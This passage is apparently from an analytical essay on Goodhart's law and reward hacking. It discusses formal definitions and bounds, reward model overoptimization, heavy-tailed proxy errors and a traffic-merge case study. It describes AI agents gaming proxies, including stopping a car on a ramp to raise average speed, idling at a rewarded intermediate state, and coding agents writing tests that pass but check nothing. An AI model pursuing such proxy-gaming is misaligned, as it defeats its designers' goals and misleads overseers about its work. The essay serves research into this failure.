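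$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{base}}}\!\left[\frac{\tilde{R}-J(\pi_{\text{base}},\tilde{R})}{\sigma_{\tilde{R}}}\cdot\frac{R-J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)}{\sigma_R}\right] = r > 0.$$

This is the ordinary correlation coefficient, calculated over the base policy's behavior. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy, $J(\pi,R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)$.

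Each part of the definition solves a problem with earlier attempts. Training an agent on the exact opposite of the true reward will lower the true reward, but this would not count as hacking a proxy, because the training reward was never a reasonable stand-in for the goal. Requiring a positive correlation rules this case out. The comparison with the base policy settles how bad a result has to be to count as hacking. Optimizing the proxy must leave people worse off than ordinary behaviour did.

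Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition on five tasks from earlier research, including traffic control. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy. Unrestrained optimization of the proxy then pushed the true reward below the base policy's level. They attribute this to the correlation no longer holding for states and actions that are rare under the base policy, such as stopping indefinitely on an on-ramp, which human drivers hardly ever do.

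Under this definition, causal Goodhart can occur without reward hacking. In the earlier example of padded answers, harmless padding bypasses the goal but leaves expected quality at 0, the base policy's average. This isn't reward hacking because the true reward hasn't fallen. It becomes reward hacking if readers dislike the padding and expected quality drops to $-0.4$.

### What the correlation guarantees

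A correlation under the base policy does offer some protection to an agent that stays close to that policy. To measure closeness, Laidlaw and colleagues use the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures:

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)} - 1\right].$$

The divergence is zero if the two policies behave identically. If the new policy keeps only behaviours that took up half of the base policy's time, in the same proportions as before, the ratio for each of those behaviours is 2 and the divergence is 1. If it keeps only behaviours that took up a fifth of the time, again in the same proportions, the divergence is 4.

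Let $g$ be a policy's average gain in the proxy over the base policy, and $h$ its average gain in true reward, both in standard deviations. Their Theorem 5.1 applies to any policy that never does anything the base policy never does:

$$h \;\ge\; \frac{g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}.$$

The gain in true reward is at least the gain in the proxy minus a penalty for straying from the base policy, all divided by the correlation.

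The proof splits the standardized proxy into $r$ times the standardized true reward and a remainder. Under the base policy, the remainder has mean zero and variance $1-r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the mean of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times the square root of the divergence. The penalty is therefore the most the remainder could add to the proxy's rise, and any rise beyond that must come from the true reward.

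With $r = 0.6$, the factor $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is 0.8. A policy with a divergence of 1 has a penalty of 0.8. If it raises the proxy by 0.9 standard deviations, the true reward must rise by at least $(0.9-0.8)/0.6$, or about 0.17. A second policy raises the proxy by 1.5 but has a divergence of 4, so its penalty is 1.6 and the bound is about $-0.17$. It improves the proxy more than the first policy does, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the true reward rises, although it might.

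Laidlaw and colleagues show that a weaker correlation lowers the best guarantee the bound can give, even though the bound divides by $r$. The bound can never exceed $(1-\sqrt{1-r^2})/r$ times the square root of the divergence, and this ceiling falls as $r$ falls. At $r = 0.6$ and a divergence of 1, the ceiling is one third of a standard deviation.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a sharper bound by solving for the worst true reward that is compatible with the correlation. In the same notation, it is

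$$r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}.$$

For the two policies above, this gives about 0.19 and $-0.16$. The bound is tight, so some true reward with the required correlation would leave the bolder policy 0.16 standard deviations below the base policy. Liu and colleagues add that the true reward can be arbitrarily low in states the base policy never visits, because the correlation does not constrain it there.

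A policy can fall below the base policy's true score without doing anything new. Suppose the base policy is a language model that writes answers of five lengths equally often, and a proxy scores them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 from shortest to longest. Their true scores are 0, 6, 7, 8 and 5, because the shortest answers are useless and the longest ones ramble. The correlation between proxy and true scores is 0.61. A model that always writes the longest kind of answer gets a true score of 5, below the base policy's average of 5.2. This is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, but only the proportions are unfamiliar, since a fifth of the answers the designer saw were of this kind.

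### Staying with the means

In the previous section's causal graphs, acting on a means also seemed to advance the goal. But *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how an agent can reach a means that does lead to the goal, then stop before reaching the goal.

The example has three states, and at each step the agent chooses to move or stay. In the common state the reward is 0, and each attempt to move succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$. A successful move leads to the means state, where the reward is $-1$. One more move leads to the goal state, which gives a large reward $M$ and returns the agent to the common state. For example, a musician might wait months for an invitation, spend a tedious day rehearsing and then give a concert he loves.

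Let $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, plus one at the means and one at the goal. It earns 99 in 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best possible average.

Now suppose the proxy matches the true reward except at the means, where it gives a reward of $M/20 = 5$. The agent that always moves earns 105 per cycle, or 1.03 per step. An agent that reaches the means and stays there earns 5 per step, so optimization favours staying. But staying earns a true reward of $-1$ per step, the lowest average any policy can have.

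Marklund and colleagues also work out when this happens. If the proxy pays $\hat{r}_1$, $\hat{r}_2$ and $\hat{r}_3$ in the common state, the means and the goal, staying at the means is optimal when

$$\hat{r}_2 > \hat{r}_1 \quad\text{and}\quad \hat{r}_2 > \frac{\hat{r}_1+\epsilon\,\hat{r}_3}{1+\epsilon}.$$

With the numbers above, the threshold is about 0.99. A reward of 0.5 for reaching the means does no harm, because the agent still prefers to go on to the goal. A reward of 1, a hundredth of the reward for the goal, keeps the agent at the means forever.

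The paper's main theorem concerns proxies that mix a state's reward with its value, which is the reward expected from that state onwards, relative to the long-run average. The means has a reward of $-1$, but its value is about 97 points higher than the common state's because the goal is one step away. A proxy that is 97% reward and 3% value therefore gives about 1.9 at the means, which is above the threshold. The theorem states that for any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, the agent will stay at the means if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough.

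Such mixing can arise when a program learns a reward from human choices. A person comparing two short clips of an agent may prefer the one that ends in a promising position, while the standard learning method assumes that she is judging only the rewards within each clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that the method learns the value function instead of the reward if people choose in this forward-looking way between single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states.

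Marklund and colleagues give a real example from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which a character has to use a ladder to get a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. They read the boat race in the same way, since its designers rewarded intermediate targets. They expect trouble where an agent can rarely revisit the rewarding states but can easily revisit the promising ones. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they leave a more general result to future work.

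In this example, the agent fails in a state that the base policy already visits. If the base policy is the one that always moves, it visits all three states, and the proxy's correlation with the true reward is 0.998. The proxy's value at the means isn't extreme either, since its value at the goal is 20 times as large. But the agent goes from being at the means one step in 102 to being there practically every step, which is a divergence of about 101 between the states the two policies visit. Theorem 5.1 also holds for states alone when rewards don't depend on actions. Its bound here is $-0.20$ standard deviations, almost exactly what the agent loses, so the theorem correctly gives no guarantee despite the nearly perfect correlation.

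### When the association breaks and why

All of this supports the claim that correlations are unreliable outside the conditions in which people observed them. It is less clear that leaving those conditions explains the failures.

One reason to doubt this is that good policies also leave familiar conditions. While proving the ceiling on their bound, Laidlaw and colleagues show that raising the proxy by $g$ standard deviations requires a divergence of at least $g^2$. The same inequality applies to the true reward, so an agent that improved commutes by two standard deviations through legitimate means would also have a divergence of at least 4. Any large improvement requires unfamiliar behaviour, so such behaviour doesn't distinguish a hacked reward from a successful one.

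Theorem 5.1 doesn't contradict this, because it guarantees safety near the base policy but doesn't imply failure far from it. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, for every correlation between 0 and 1, there are problems in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy can raise the bound above zero.

Their definition also covers failures with quite different mechanisms. In one of the five tasks, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered. This counts as reward hacking because the robot gets less true reward than the base policy. But Krakovna and Kumar would call it tampering and classify it as causal, because the robot has interfered with its own observations.

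The boat race raises the same difficulty for Krakovna and Kumar's mapping, because going in circles seems to fit their own definition of causal Goodhart. Making progress along the track and circling both cause the boat to hit blocks, so the graph is again $G \rightarrow M \leftarrow W$. They reserve the category for tampering because their mapping sorts failures by the stage at which the specification went wrong. That is a reasonable way to divide the work of fixing them, but it doesn't show that the boat failed for a different kind of reason from the agent that collects rocks.

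An agent can also leave familiar conditions without any quantity becoming extreme. Most kitchens have dirty dishes after dinner and dishes in the cupboards, but very rarely dirty dishes in the cupboards. If a household robot earns reward for clear counters and puts the dishes away unwashed, the counters are no clearer than on any other evening. A divergence calculated over whole states would detect the new combination, but a check for unusually high proxy values would not. The unfamiliarity of the combination doesn't explain the failure, which happened because the robot found a way to clear the counters without washing anything.

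*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* points out that Garrabrant's scheme defines extremal failure statistically and adversarial failure in terms of agents. A statistical definition can identify where a relation breaks without explaining why. Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* separates these questions by sorting Goodhart failures according to what someone got wrong about the causal diagram: which variables affect which (structure), the shape of an effect (function), or the random influences on it (randomness). How the error arose is a separate question. The diagram may have been wrong from the start, the world may have changed since the person learned it, or their own intervention may have worked through a causal path that the diagram left out.

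The five lengths of answer involve an error of function, because the designer assumed that longer is always better when the data already showed otherwise. Picking the longest answers from the old pile gives an average true score of 5, and so does training a model to write answers that long, so the failure is not causal by Garrabrant's sampling test. The kitchen failure is causal by the same test. A homeowner who picks past evenings with clear counters will find that the dishes were nearly always clean. Clear counters stop indicating clean dishes only when the robot clears them by skipping the washing.

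## The case that the kinds overlap and can look alike

By Garrabrant's sampling test, causal Goodhart should go away when someone picks existing cases with a high proxy value instead of creating new ones. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use the term for a failure that can occur even when someone only picks existing cases. They describe causal Goodhart as a generalization of regressional Goodhart and expect the two to look similar in their data. If they are right, a disappointing result isn't enough to tell which kind of failure produced it, and part of the dispute between the causal and extremal accounts may be about terminology.

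### Picking the best of many answers

Gao and colleagues studied how far one can optimize a language model against a reward model (a program trained on people's preferences to score answers) before the answers get worse. They used two methods. In best-of-$n$ selection, the language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring answer is kept. The other method, reinforcement learning, changes the language model itself.

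Human judgments are expensive, so a reward model with six billion parameters replaced the human judges. This "gold" model compared pairs of answers to the same prompt, and smaller reward models trained on these comparisons served as proxies. The gold score counted as the true reward. Under both methods, it rose at first and later fell.

To describe this curve, Gao and colleagues use a distance $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-$n$ selection, $d^2 = \log n - (n-1)/n$, so $d$ is 0 for a single answer, about 2.4 for the best of 1,000 and about 3.2 for the best of 60,000. The gold score closely followed

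$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

They chose this formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, then checked it on new results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how steeply the gold score climbs at first, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the curve bends down. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to $d$. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between its slope and $\alpha$ to regressional Goodhart, because a fixed share of the optimization goes into selecting noise. They expect the bend to be mostly extremal Goodhart, which occurs as the proxy scores answers unlike those it was trained on. Normally distributed noise can't explain the bend, because with such noise the expected gold score would always rise with the proxy score.

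"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" uses answer length as an example of causal Goodhart. Suppose informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model learns to reward length. Picking answers with high scores then yields longer answers that are no better. Noise is similar, because it correlates with a high score but selecting for it doesn't improve quality. This kind of causal failure would therefore make the gold score rise more slowly, as noise does, without making its curve bend.

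Gao and colleagues also use length to illustrate extremal Goodhart. In this version, longer answers are better throughout the training data but stop being better beyond some length. In other experiments with the same kind of prompts, they had seen optimized models write very long answers when a short one would have been better, which fits either causal or extremal Goodhart.

### Why picking does not always restore the correlation

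In the earlier example of padded answers, picking long answers from a large mixed pile gave an expected quality of 1, while padding average answers to the same length gave 0. Best-of-$n$ selection also picks answers, so by Garrabrant's test it should avoid the second result. But its candidates all come from one model answering one prompt, and they probably differ much less in knowledge than answers by many writers do.

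Suppose knowledge $C$ has a variance of 0.1 among these candidates instead of 1, while the amount of padding still has a variance of 1. An answer two units longer than average then has an expected quality of

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid L = 2] = \frac{0.1}{0.1 + 1} \times 2 \approx 0.18.$$

Reaching this length takes little selection, since the longest of 22 such answers is on average two units longer than the mean. The small average gain in quality, 0.18, would also be hard to detect. Quality among these answers has a standard deviation of about 1, so a researcher would need about 130 prompts for that gain to be two standard errors above zero. If all the candidates reflected exactly the same knowledge, the expected quality would be 0, the same as for an average answer padded on purpose.

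Picking long answers can even do harm. If each unit of padding lowers quality by 0.2, the expected quality of long answers is still 0.8 in the mixed pile, but it is $-0.18$ among one model's answers to one prompt. Length therefore predicts higher quality across writers but lower quality within this narrower group, although nobody has intervened on anything.

The two views are therefore compatible if the sampling test applies only to cases like those in which the designer saw the correlation. A change in the set of answers may not matter much in Gao and colleagues' experiment, because their proxies learned from pairs of answers to the same prompt. Those pairs would already show a weak link between length and quality, so length would be an ordinary noisy signal and the shortfall from selecting on it would be regressional. The change matters more when a reward model learns from many writers'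 answers and then scores those of a single model.

Manheim and Garrabrant wouldn't call either version causal. They consider a person who thinks that a metric $M$ tracks a goal $G$ directly, when both depend on a shared cause $X$ that she has ignored:

$$M \sim N(X, \sigma_M^2), \qquad G \sim N(X, \sigma_G^2).$$

Among cases with the same $X$, the metric carries no information about the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant say that selecting within such a group resembles extremal Goodhart because the conditions have changed. They treat an ignored intermediary similarly. A hospital that treats thermometer readings as direct measurements of infection ignores the step from infection to fever, which is a source of noise. If it uses the readings only to select patients, this mistake about causes produces a regressional or extremal failure.

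Manheim insists on the distinction in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018), where he writes that acting on a wrong causal model is causal Goodhart only if the action itself changes how things are connected. People who kill birds to protect their crops, for example, may forget that the birds also eat pests. Manheim finds causal Goodhart more worrying than the other two kinds. One common precaution is to have an AI system choose low-impact actions, but the system would estimate the impact with the same faulty causal model that led to the mistake.

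Manheim and Garrabrant classify a failure by what someone did to the system, while Gao and colleagues classify it by why the proxy and the goal were correlated. If the two were correlated because they share a cause, and selecting for the proxy doesn't improve that cause, the failure is causal only in Gao and colleagues' usage.

### Other ways of drawing the lines

The typology of structure, function and randomness, which Mateusz wrote up from a colleague's ideas, draws the boundaries differently again. It also translates Garrabrant's four kinds into mistakes about a causal diagram, which normally runs from an intervention to a target and from the target to a measurement. In its version, regressional Goodhart occurs when the intervention also affects the measurement directly. The basketball coach's thick-soled shoes fit that description, but Manheim and Garrabrant would class them as metric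 manipulation, a form of causal Goodhart. In the typology, "causal" covers mistakes about the structure of the diagram, such as intervening on something that doesn't affect the target. Extremal failure becomes a special case of getting the shape of an effect wrong.

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies the four kinds of Goodhart to programs that write code. It defines regressional Goodhart as a correlation that weakens under optimization, though Garrabrant's definition doesn't require any weakening. The agents in its extremal and causal examples might have written the same file. In the extremal example, an agent that is supposed to maximize test coverage writes tests that run every line but check nothing. In the causal example, an agent that is supposed to add unit tests writes ones that pass, without the careful work that normally makes tests a sign of good code.

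*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* criticizes the taxonomy for mixing statistical and agent-based definitions, which makes it hard to prove that the categories are mutually exclusive or exhaustive. This is one reason to expect the kinds to overlap. The critic had come to think that this mix may still be the best anyone can do, and proposed testing the taxonomy by sorting a large collection of known examples into it.

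### When errors have heavy tails

The argument that noise can't make the goal fall depends on the kind of noise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the model $M = G + \xi$, in which the error $\xi$ is independent of the goal $G$. As selection for high $M$ becomes stricter, the effect on $G$ depends largely on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare.

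If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the expected goal keeps rising as selection tightens, although the correlation among the selected cases slowly goes to zero. If the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the expected goal rises and then levels off. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law, since further selection is useless but harmless. If the error instead follows a power law, so that huge errors are rare but not negligible, the expected goal rises and then falls back towards the population average. In this strong version, the cases with the largest errors get the highest scores, whatever their quality.

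For example, suppose the quality of answers is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and a scorer measures it exactly, except that a bug adds a bonus of up to a million points to one answer in a thousand, chosen at random. Someone who keeps the highest-scoring of 20 answers gets an average quality of about 9.4. Someone who keeps the highest-scoring of 20,000 will almost certainly get an answer with a bonus, and the average quality falls to about 5. The bug was there from the start, and selecting didn't change any answer.

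By Garrabrant's definitions, this failure is both regressional, because the person has selected for error, and extremal, because scores above 10 behave quite differently from those below 10. Such errors could spoil a proxy that seems excellent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results suggest that, with a heavy-tailed error, keeping less than the top 14% of cases can be counterproductive even if the proxy has a 0.99 correlation with the goal.

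However, independent errors can do only limited harm. A case with a higher goal value needs less upward error to pass any given threshold, so selection can never favour low goal values over high ones. Selecting by a faulty score can therefore bring no improvement, but on average the result can't be worse than picking at random.

That limit disappears if the error depends on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and work through two cases. When the goal and the error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, selection keeps improving the goal, as before. They call this benign. In their other case, the goal is never below zero, and large errors are more common where the goal is low. Selecting ever higher proxy values then drives the expected goal to zero, the worst possible value:

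$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \sim \left(\frac{\eta}{m}\right)^{b-1}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the smallest possible error and $b$ sets how quickly large errors become rare. A larger $b$ means a lighter tail, but it makes the goal fall faster, which is the opposite of what one might expect from the independent case. The tail alone therefore doesn't determine how severe the failure is.

It may be hard to tell which case applies to a real system. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) points out that when the candidates are trained models, their distribution depends on the training objective, starting values, stopping rule and architecture, among other things. A correlation measured on ordinary candidates is weak evidence about the tails of that distribution.

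Causal structure is one source of dependence between the goal and the error. In a 2025 workshop paper, *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi argue that a model that learns from causally structured data without taking the structure into account can end up with a proxy at odds with the true goal. They distinguish three structures: a confounder (a shared cause), a cascade, and one they call "mirror confounding". *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) derives a similar failure from a simple formula, in which the learned reward is a weighted average of what users actually accept and a spurious feature that happened to please the raters. Stronger optimization can let the spurious feature dominate. In one example, training lowers the rate of acceptable answers even though the reward seemed predictive beforehand. The spurious feature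 enters the formula the same way noise would, regardless of why it was correlated with approval.

### One failure under two descriptions

Causal and extremal Goodhart are labeled inconsistently, but they also overlap in substance. Extremal Goodhart concerns which situations occur, and interventions change that. If someone records enough about each situation, a causal failure will also show up as a shift away from familiar conditions.

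In the umbrella example, 27 of 100 ordinary days are rainy with umbrellas and 7 are dry with umbrellas. If someone hands out umbrellas every morning, dry days with umbrellas rise from 7% of all days to 70%, while rainy days with umbrellas rise only from 27% to 30%. The chi-squared divergence from ordinary days is about 6.3, compared with about 1.9 if someone merely picks days when people are carrying umbrellas. The intervention therefore moves further from ordinary conditions than the selection does, by making a rare combination common without pushing any quantity to an extreme value.

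This failure is both causal and extremal. It is causal because something other than rain caused the umbrellas to appear. It is extremal, in the broad sense that Laidlaw and colleagues' divergence captures, because the old link between umbrellas and rain came from a mix of days that no longer occurs.

How unfamiliar the new situations look depends on what the designer records. A company that records only the length of each answer will see nothing odd about a padded answer of length 2, because many ordinary answers are that long. If it also records how much each answer repeats itself, and ordinary answers never do, the padded answer is unlike anything in its records. Theorem 5.1, which protects the true reward near the base policy, would then give no guarantee.

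The same choice affects Garrabrant's test. Among old days picked by umbrellas alone, it rained on 79%. But if old days are picked to match the new situation in full, with seven dry umbrella days for every three rainy ones, it rained on 30%, the same share as after the handouts. The failure then seems to occur under sampling too. To detect a causal failure, the test has to match cases on the proxy alone and let everything else vary.

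El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation of a recommender system combines all these features. A program shows a user a series of items, and her taste drifts towards what she has already seen. The designers choose among 100,000 versions of the program by estimating how satisfied each would leave her, but they underestimate how strongly her taste drifts. Estimated and true satisfaction have a correlation of 0.8 across the versions. But the version with the highest estimate, 61,099, has a true score of only 986, while the best version has a true score of 56,539.

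The designers only select among programs, but each program intervenes on the user. The difference between estimated and true satisfaction also appears to have a heavy tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard this simple model as strong evidence about real recommender systems, but it does show that one failure can be described as causal, extremal and regressional at once.

The descriptions still aren't interchangeable. The truncated cloud of points in the previous section is an extremal failure without any intervention. The causal graph, unlike the size of the shift, distinguishes a failed intervention from a successful one, because it shows whether the route to a high proxy value passes through the goal.

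### Three tests

A designer who can experiment has three ways to tell the kinds apart.

A researcher can compare cases selected for a high value of the correlate with cases in which someone has set it to the same value. If the selected cases do well and the others don't, the failure is causal. In Ashton's barometer problem, for example, going out without a coat is fine after a genuine high reading but not after a faked one. The selected cases should come from the base policy and from the same range of situations in which the researcher first saw the correlation. Within a narrow group, such as one model's answers to one prompt, selecting for the correlate may do almost as badly as setting it, and the comparison will then show very little.

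Gao and colleagues' two methods allow a rough version of this test, since best-of-$n$ selects from the original model's answers, while reinforcement learning changes the model. At equal proxy scores, the two methods had fairly similar gold scores, though reinforcement learning did worse at first and eventually reached a higher peak. If acting on correlates had been the main problem, reinforcement learning would probably have stayed behind. But it can also improve answers in ways that selection can't, which might have hidden some causal failure. The gold standard was also a reward model, so any padding that raised its scores would have counted as an improvement.

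If somewhat longer answers really are better and only very long ones are worse, a small push towards length will help. If length is an inert correlate, meaning that changing it has no effect on the goal, even a small push will yield no gain. To tell these cases apart, the designer has to change length and leave the other features alone. The early rise in Gao and colleagues' gold scores, for example, doesn't show that length was useful, because their proxies could respond to many features at once, including ones that are part of quality.

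She should also try several strengths of optimization, because the true reward may change direction more than once as optimization increases. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that rules this out for best-of-$n$ selection. It says that any bounded true reward must rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. That seems too strong. Suppose an answer's true reward is 1 if its proxy score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 otherwise. The average true reward is then 0.40 for a single answer, 0.61 for the best of 3 by proxy score, 0.05 for the best of 50 and 0.99 for the best of 5,000. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's computations for one type of error also showed the goal rising, falling and rising again, though they warn that the numbers may not be reliable.

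Whether the goal lags or falls helps narrow down the cause. Normally distributed noise makes the goal rise more slowly than the proxy suggests but doesn't make it fall, and raising an inert correlate leaves it unchanged. If the goal falls, the cause may be unfamiliar conditions, a harmful way of raising the proxy, or a heavy-tailed error. Independent errors can't push the goal below the base policy's average, so a drop below that level must have another cause. On Gao and colleagues' fitted curve for best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at $d = \alpha/\beta$. Independent noise with a heavy enough tail could explain the decline between these points, but not the further decline past the second.

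This is what each kind predicts when it occurs alone:

| Kind of failure | Is setting worse than selecting? | Small push | Large push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional, normal error | No | Goal rises less than the proxy | Goal still rises, but lags |
| Regressional, independent heavy-tailed error | No | Goal rises less than the proxy | Goal may fall back, but not below the base average |
| Extremal | No | Goal rises | Goal stops rising or falls, possibly below the base average |
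| Causal, inert correlate | Yes | No gain | No gain |
| Causal, harmful route | Yes | Goal falls | Goal falls further |

In the table, a push means selecting more strictly in the regressional rows and changing the correlate itself in the causal rows. Either kind of push can produce an extremal failure.

Adversarial Goodhart has no row because another agent can produce any of these patterns. An applicant who inflates a worthless credential creates an inert correlate, or a harmful one if she neglects her real work to do it. In a reply to *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, Manheim says that all multi-agent failures are really single-agent failures caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination. To recognize the adversarial kind, a designer has to find out who raised the proxy and what they wanted.

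## Vehicle speed in place of commute time

Pan and colleagues' clearest example of rewarding a correlate instead of a constituent is the car that stops on a highway ramp. Causal and extremal Goodhart both seem to describe it, so it is useful for trying to tell them apart.

### The merge experiment

Pan and colleagues used Flow, a traffic simulator built on an older program called SUMO. Most of the cars follow a standard model of human driving, going as fast as they can and braking when they get too close to the car in front. The agent controls the rest. For each car it controls, it observes the position and speed of that car and the cars directly ahead and behind, then chooses how hard to accelerate or brake.

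Pan and colleagues trained neural networks of many sizes on a reward that used average speed in place of commute time. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway cars slightly. Above a certain size, the networks learned to stop on the ramp instead, and the true reward dropped sharply while the proxy reward rose. They call this qualitative change in behaviour a phase transition, and it is hard to predict from the trend among smaller networks.

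In another experiment, giving an agent in the traffic simulator finer control over its acceleration left the proxy reward roughly the same but lowered the true reward. An agent can apparently become worse for commuters without scoring higher on the proxy, perhaps because the proxy gives similar scores to behaviours with very different true rewards.

Laidlaw and colleagues measured the effect in their own version of the merge. A policy that imitates human drivers had a true reward of −2,280. An agent trained directly on the true reward scored −930, so much better driving was possible. An agent trained on average speed scored −57,380, about 25 times as bad as the imitation policy.

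### Nine proxies, five failures

The merge is one of nine proxies that Pan and colleagues tested. This is how often the true reward fell as they made the networks larger:

| Type of error | True reward fell | Proxies that failed | Proxies that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong feature | 3 of 4 | Speed for commute time; no political cost; medical risk for expense | Penalty for shooting (Atari) |
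| Misweighting | 1 of 4 | Light penalty for changing lanes | Light penalty for acceleration; low weight on health; low weight on smooth movement (Atari) |
| Scope | 1 of 1 | Speed near the merge only | None |

These counts don't show that wrong features are three times as dangerous as wrong weights. Four of the eight proxies in the first two rows failed, and if those failures had fallen at random, at least three would have landed in the first row 24% of the time. The proxies also aren't a random sample. Researchers built them by hand to study reward hacking, and four of the nine share one traffic simulator.

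The counts also depend on what the researchers varied. The Atari proxy with too little weight on smooth movement did no harm as the networks grew, but when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward rose and then fell. Counting that as a failure would bring the misweighting failures to two of four. The proxy that penalizes shooting did not count as a failure because larger networks flew better and earned points by surviving. But some agents exploited a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level, where it survives without shooting or advancing.

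Even which quantity counts as the goal can be arbitrary. In Pan and colleagues' insulin task, the goal is to reduce the patient's spending and the proxy is medical risk. Laidlaw and colleagues use the same kind of simulation with the roles reversed: health is the goal, and the proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin. The true reward fell in both studies.

Two of the three wrong-feature failures are mainly omissions. In the pandemic task, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. These benefits were real, and the harm came from a political cost that the proxy left out. In the insulin task, larger networks prevented more emergencies but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues put an emergency visit at \$1,350 and a unit of insulin at \$0.32, so preventing one visit would pay for about 4,200 units, but the larger networks' extra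 insulin cost more than they saved.

That leaves speed as the only clear case of rewarding a correlate. The scope proxy also rewards speed, but only near the merge, so it may be a second example combined with another error. The study shows that this kind of failure can happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often.

### What an average of speeds leaves out

Suppose nineteen cars are driving along a highway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and one car is waiting to join them. If it merges at 20 m/s and the others slow to 27 m/s, the average speed is

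$$\frac{19 \times 27 + 20}{20} = 26.65 \text{ m/s}.$$

If it stops on the ramp and the others keep going at 30 m/s, the average is

$$\frac{19 \times 30 + 0}{20} = 28.5 \text{ m/s}.$$

Stopping takes 1 m/s off the average, but the faster highway cars add 2.85 m/s.

Whether holding the ramp car reduces total commute time depends on how long it waits. A kilometre takes 33.3 seconds at 30 m/s and 37.0 seconds at 27 m/s. If the slowdown lasts for a kilometre, holding the ramp car saves each highway car 3.7 seconds, or about 70 seconds across all nineteen. Holding it for half a minute would therefore reduce total commute time by about 40 seconds, while holding it for ten minutes would add about 530 seconds. The average speed while the car waits is 28.5 m/s in both cases.

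For a single car on a fixed route, speed determines commute time rather than just correlating with it. A car that covers a distance $d$ at a constant speed $v$ takes exactly $d/v$, so driving faster always shortens the trip. This relationship can fail when speed is averaged over cars, because a stopped car contributes zero to the average however long it waits, while its commute time can grow without limit. The agent can therefore raise the average speed by making one commute very long and nineteen others slightly shorter.

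An agent that plans ahead wouldn't stop the car if it were the only one merging, because after the merge all twenty cars could drive at 30 m/s, which is faster than the 28.5 m/s average with one car stopped. Stopping is worthwhile if more cars keep arriving on the ramp, because each would slow the highway again by merging, and the stopped car blocks them. But the queued cars also lower the average. With two cars stopped on the ramp it is 27.1 m/s, still higher than with steady merging, but with three it is only 25.9 m/s. Stopping can raise the average because highway cars greatly outnumber ramp cars, as they do in Pan and colleagues' simulation.

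### Speed and throughput

A highway authority may care about throughput, the number of cars that get through in an hour, as well as the time each one takes. This flow equals speed multiplied by density (the number of cars per kilometre). Assume that speed falls in a straight line as the road fills up, from 100 km/h when it is empty to zero when it holds 120 cars per kilometre. The flow at speed $v$ is then

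$$q = 120\,v\left(1 - \frac{v}{100}\right).$$

| Speed (km/h) | Cars per km | Cars per hour | Time to drive 10 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96 | 1,920 | 30 min |
| 50 | 60 | 3,000 | 12 min |
| 80 | 24 | 1,920 | 7 min 30 s |
| 90 | 12 | 1,080 | 6 min 40 s |

Real roads don't follow this formula exactly, but it shows how speed can be high while throughput is low, since cars go fastest when very few are on the road.

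Suppose that 1,920 cars an hour want to use this highway, which can carry them all at either 20 km/h or 80 km/h. If a controller clears a jam and keeps traffic moving at 80 km/h, it takes more than 22 minutes off every 10-kilometre drive and, once the jam has cleared, can admit every car. Raising the speed to 90 km/h saves each driver another 50 seconds, but the road then carries only 1,080 cars an hour, so the queue at the ramps grows by 840 cars an hour. After one hour, a driver at the back of that queue will wait about 47 minutes.

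Rewarding speed does what the designer hoped up to 80 km/h, but above that it leaves people stranded. This looks like extremal Goodhart, although the agent can only exceed 80 km/h by keeping cars off the road.

### Two studies, opposite correlations

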